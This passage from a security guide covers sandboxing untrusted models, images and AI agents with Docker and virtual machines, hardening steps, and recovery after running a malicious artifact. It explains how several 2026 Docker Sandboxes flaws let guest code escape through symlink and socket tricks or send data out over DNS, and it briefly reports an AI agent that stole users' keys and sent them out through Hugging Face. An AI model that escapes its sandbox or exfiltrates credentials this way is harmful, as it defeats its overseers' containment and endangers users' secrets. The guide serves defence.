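Users should not give the artifact any secrets, including through environment variables. They should share only the folders it needs, make them read-only, and never share the Docker socket. Instead of sharing the socket, Docker Sandboxes gives the agent a separate Docker daemon inside the virtual machine.

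Finally, users should block outgoing traffic. Removing network access entirely is safer than allowing a list of permitted sites. The AI agent that attacked Hugging Face users in November 2026 sent the stolen keys to Hugging Face itself, a site many companies would have permitted.

Read-only access still exposes a file's contents. In Docker's clone mode, an agent works on its own copy of a project and cannot change the original, but it can still read any passwords in the project folder. Users need to store passwords outside that folder.

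### How code escaped from Docker's virtual machines

On September 15, 2026, Docker announced two flaws in Docker Sandboxes that it had fixed eight days earlier, in version 0.42.0. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) explains both. The more serious one, CVE-2026-77179, affected Macs:

1. A program on the Mac gives the virtual machine access to the shared folder and remembers the paths of files in it.
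2. The attacker's code, inside the virtual machine, removes a file and replaces the folder that contained it with a symbolic link to another place on the Mac.
3. The program on the Mac reopens the file using the old path, follows the link and leaves the shared folder.

The attacker could then read or change any file available to the account that ran the virtual machine, and possibly run code on the Mac. Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10. Docker had said in its documentation since March that sandboxes did not follow links out of the shared folder.

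The other flaw, CVE-2026-79994, was in a feature that lets a sandbox connect to sockets in the shared folder. Docker checked that the socket was inside the folder, but before Docker connected, an attacker could replace part of the path with a link and reach other sockets on the host. If those included the Docker socket, the attacker could probably have taken control of the daemon.

CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Docker*, a notice from the French government's cybersecurity agency, lists remote code execution among the risks. But an attacker must first get code running in the sandbox, for instance in a package the agent installs. Neither Docker nor CISA had reported any attacks by mid-September.

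Researchers found other weaknesses in the same product in 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) explains that sandboxes did not apply their list of permitted sites to DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. An attacker could therefore send out data disguised as the names of sites to look up. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) describes how code could write to a folder that the user had shared as read-only.

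The latest flaw exposed API keys, which programs use to access paid online services. Docker keeps these keys outside the virtual machine and adds them to approved requests. But a malicious update to an add-on the user had already approved could redirect those requests, along with the keys, to an attacker's server. According to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026), this affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI and GitHub, and Docker's logs did not show that Docker had sent the key. The flaw first appeared in version 0.43.0, the newest version when Docker announced the September fixes. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on November 30.

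Each of these attacks used a connection that Docker had built deliberately, and none broke the hypervisor. So a virtual machine still helps, because it has far fewer connections to the host than an ordinary container, and users can remove most of them. Docker advised people who could not install the September update to use clone mode and avoid sharing writable folders.

### Testing an unknown model on a workstation

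This example loads a language model in Safetensors format with the Transformers library. Docker Desktop already runs containers in a virtual machine. On Linux, it is safer to follow the steps inside a virtual machine with no private files.

First, the user builds an image with software from publishers they trust. The Dockerfile is:

```
FROM python:3.13-slim
RUN pip install torch transformers
COPY load.py /load.py
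ENV HOME=/tmp HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1
```

The last line puts temporary files in `/tmp` and stops the library from trying to contact Hugging Face. The file `load.py` loads the model and asks it to complete a sentence:

```
from transformers import pipeline
model = pipeline("text-generation", model="/model",
                 trust_remote_code=False)
print(model("The capital of France is"))
```

The command `docker build -t model-test .` creates the image.

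**1. Fetch the model.** Downloading copies the files without loading them:

```
hf download <account>/<model> \
    --revision <commit hash> \
    --include "*.safetensors" --include "*.json" \
    --include "*.jinja" --include "*.txt" \
    --local-dir ~/untrusted/model
```

`--revision` fixes the version, so a later download gets the same files that were checked. The `--include` options leave out pickles and Python files, and this would have stopped both the fake Qwen2 model and the cryptocurrency miner. `--local-dir` puts everything in one folder. Some older models also need `tokenizer.model`. If the model needs its own Python code, this test will fail, and the user should not turn on `trust_remote_code` just to make it pass.

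**2. Check the files.** The user runs these commands from their home folder:

```
find ~/untrusted/model -type f
python3 -I -m json.tool ~/untrusted/model/config.json \
    | grep -E "auto_map|model_file|_attn_implementation_internal"
less ~/untrusted/model/chat_template.jinja
```

The first command lists the files, so the user can look for anything unexpected, such as a weights file of only a few kilobytes. The second searches the configuration for entries that can make a loader run extra code. It uses `json.tool` to decode names that an attacker may have written in escape codes, which a plain text search would miss. The `-I` option stops Python from importing files from the current folder. Many legitimate models also contain `auto_map`, but `_attn_implementation_internal` should never appear.

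The third command opens the chat template so the user can check it for instructions, web addresses and tests for particular phrases. In older models, the template is in `tokenizer_config.json`. This check could reveal a template like those in the malicious GGUF models, but it cannot find a backdoor in the weights.

**3. Load the model.**

```
docker run --rm \
    --network none \
    --user 65534:65534 \
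    --cap-drop ALL \
    --security-opt no-new-privileges \
    --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
    --memory 16g --pids-limit 512 \
    --mount type=bind,source="$HOME/untrusted/model",target=/model,readonly \
    model-test python /load.py
```

| Option | What it does | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| `--network none` | Removes the container's outside network | Reverse shells, uploads of stolen data and downloads of more malware |
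| `--user 65534:65534` | Uses an account with no special rights, usually called "nobody" | Attacks that need root inside the container |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes all of root's special permissions | Escapes that depend on one of them |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Prevents programs from gaining rights when they start other programs | Attempts to become root through tools such as `sudo` |
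| `--read-only` and `--tmpfs /tmp` | Allow changes only in a temporary folder in memory | Changes to the installed software |
| `--memory` and `--pids-limit` | Limit memory and the number of processes | Attempts to make the computer unusable |
| `--mount ... readonly` | Shares only the model's folder and forbids changes | Theft of other files, and changes to the model |
| `--rm` | Deletes the container when it stops | Leftover files in the container |

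These restrictions are practical enough for everyday software. The *Docker backend* of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, also turns off the network, makes the file system read-only and drops all capabilities by default.

The command leaves out the GPU because a small model can give a short answer without one, and adding `--gpus all` would expose NVIDIA's toolkit and driver. People who need a GPU later should update both first. Linux users with gVisor installed can also add `--runtime=runsc`. gVisor lists Ollama as compatible, so this can work for GGUF models too.

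The same `docker run` options are useful for an unknown container image, but many images won't work without a network or root. The options also don't prevent every attack on the software that starts the container. A virtual machine is therefore a better choice for an image than for a model that the user loads with trusted software.

### The equivalent for a hosted service

A hosted service has to assume that some customers are attackers, so each customer needs a separate virtual machine. With Kata Containers, the central part of the Kubernetes settings could look like this, based on NVIDIA's example:

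```
spec:
  runtimeClassName: kata-qemu-nvidia-gpu
  automountServiceAccountToken: false
  containers:
    - name: customer-model
      image: <internal registry>/<image>@sha256:<digest>
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
        runAsUser: 65534
        allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
        readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
        capabilities:
          drop: ["ALL"]
      resources:
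        limits:
          nvidia.com/pgpu: "1"
          memory: 16Gi
```

The first setting starts the virtual machine, and the second withholds the Kubernetes token. The provider must set the container's user ID itself, because Wiz got past SAP's network filter by choosing its own user ID.

The provider also needs a network rule that blocks access to the cloud metadata service, other customers and internal systems, and allows only the connections the customer's program needs. The provider's own programs should run in a different pod from the customer's, because Wiz reached Replicate's queue through a network connection that its program shared with Replicate's. Image builds and dataset processing need the same isolation, because both have given outsiders a way into Hugging Face.

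GPUs make this kind of isolation expensive. Under NVIDIA's rule for Kata, a provider cannot divide a machine with eight GPUs among eight customers. Other systems can be more flexible. Daytona, which rents out sandboxes, says it gives each sandbox a whole GPU through passthrough.

A provider can also limit what an attacker can read after reaching the host. Confidential computing protects a model and its data while a program is using them, so control of the host should no longer be enough to read them. Red Hat now offers this for AI on customers' own hardware as a finished product. Confidential computing doesn't protect a customer who loads a malicious model into their own virtual machine.

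### What to do after running a bad artifact

1. **Disconnect the machine.** Turn off its Wi-Fi and unplug the network cable, or cut off the virtual machine's network. This stops further theft but does not undo what has already happened. Stop the container before copying any evidence out of it, and write down the image's digest or the model's commit.

2. **Replace every credential it could reach.** Do this from another device, because malware could steal the new ones too. Include SSH keys, cloud and registry tokens, API keys, saved passwords and anything in environment variables. Changing a password may not end sessions that are already open, so sign out everywhere as well. Cancel the old keys before creating new ones if possible.

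3. **Check what the attacker did with them.** Look for unfamiliar logins, new SSH keys, unexpected charges, and changes to code or build instructions. A publisher should also check for images, packages or models that nobody in the organisation released.

4. **Purge the copies.** Delete the image, any images built from it, and the model's folder. Hugging Face's tools normally keep another copy in `~/.cache/huggingface/hub`, and Ollama has its own store. Companies also need to clear their mirrors and build caches, and stop automated systems from downloading the artifact again.

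5. **Decide what to rebuild.** This depends on what the artifact could change:

| How the artifact ran | What to do with the machine |
|---|---|
| In a virtual machine with nothing shared | Delete the virtual machine |
| In a container with the restrictions above, on an up-to-date host | Delete the container, and keep the host unless there are signs of an escape |
| In a container with a writable folder | Also restore the folder from an earlier backup, including its hidden files |
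| In a privileged container, or one with the Docker socket | Rebuild the host |
| In a container on a host with a flaw that the artifact could exploit | Rebuild the host |
| Directly under the user's account, as with a malicious pickle | Rebuild the computer |

Rebuilding means erasing the disk and reinstalling the operating system. Removing malware from a user's account by hand may be possible, but the attacker could have changed any script or program there, and it is hard to be sure of finding every change. Any backup used should date from before the artifact ran, and programs should be reinstalled from their original publishers instead of copied from the backup.
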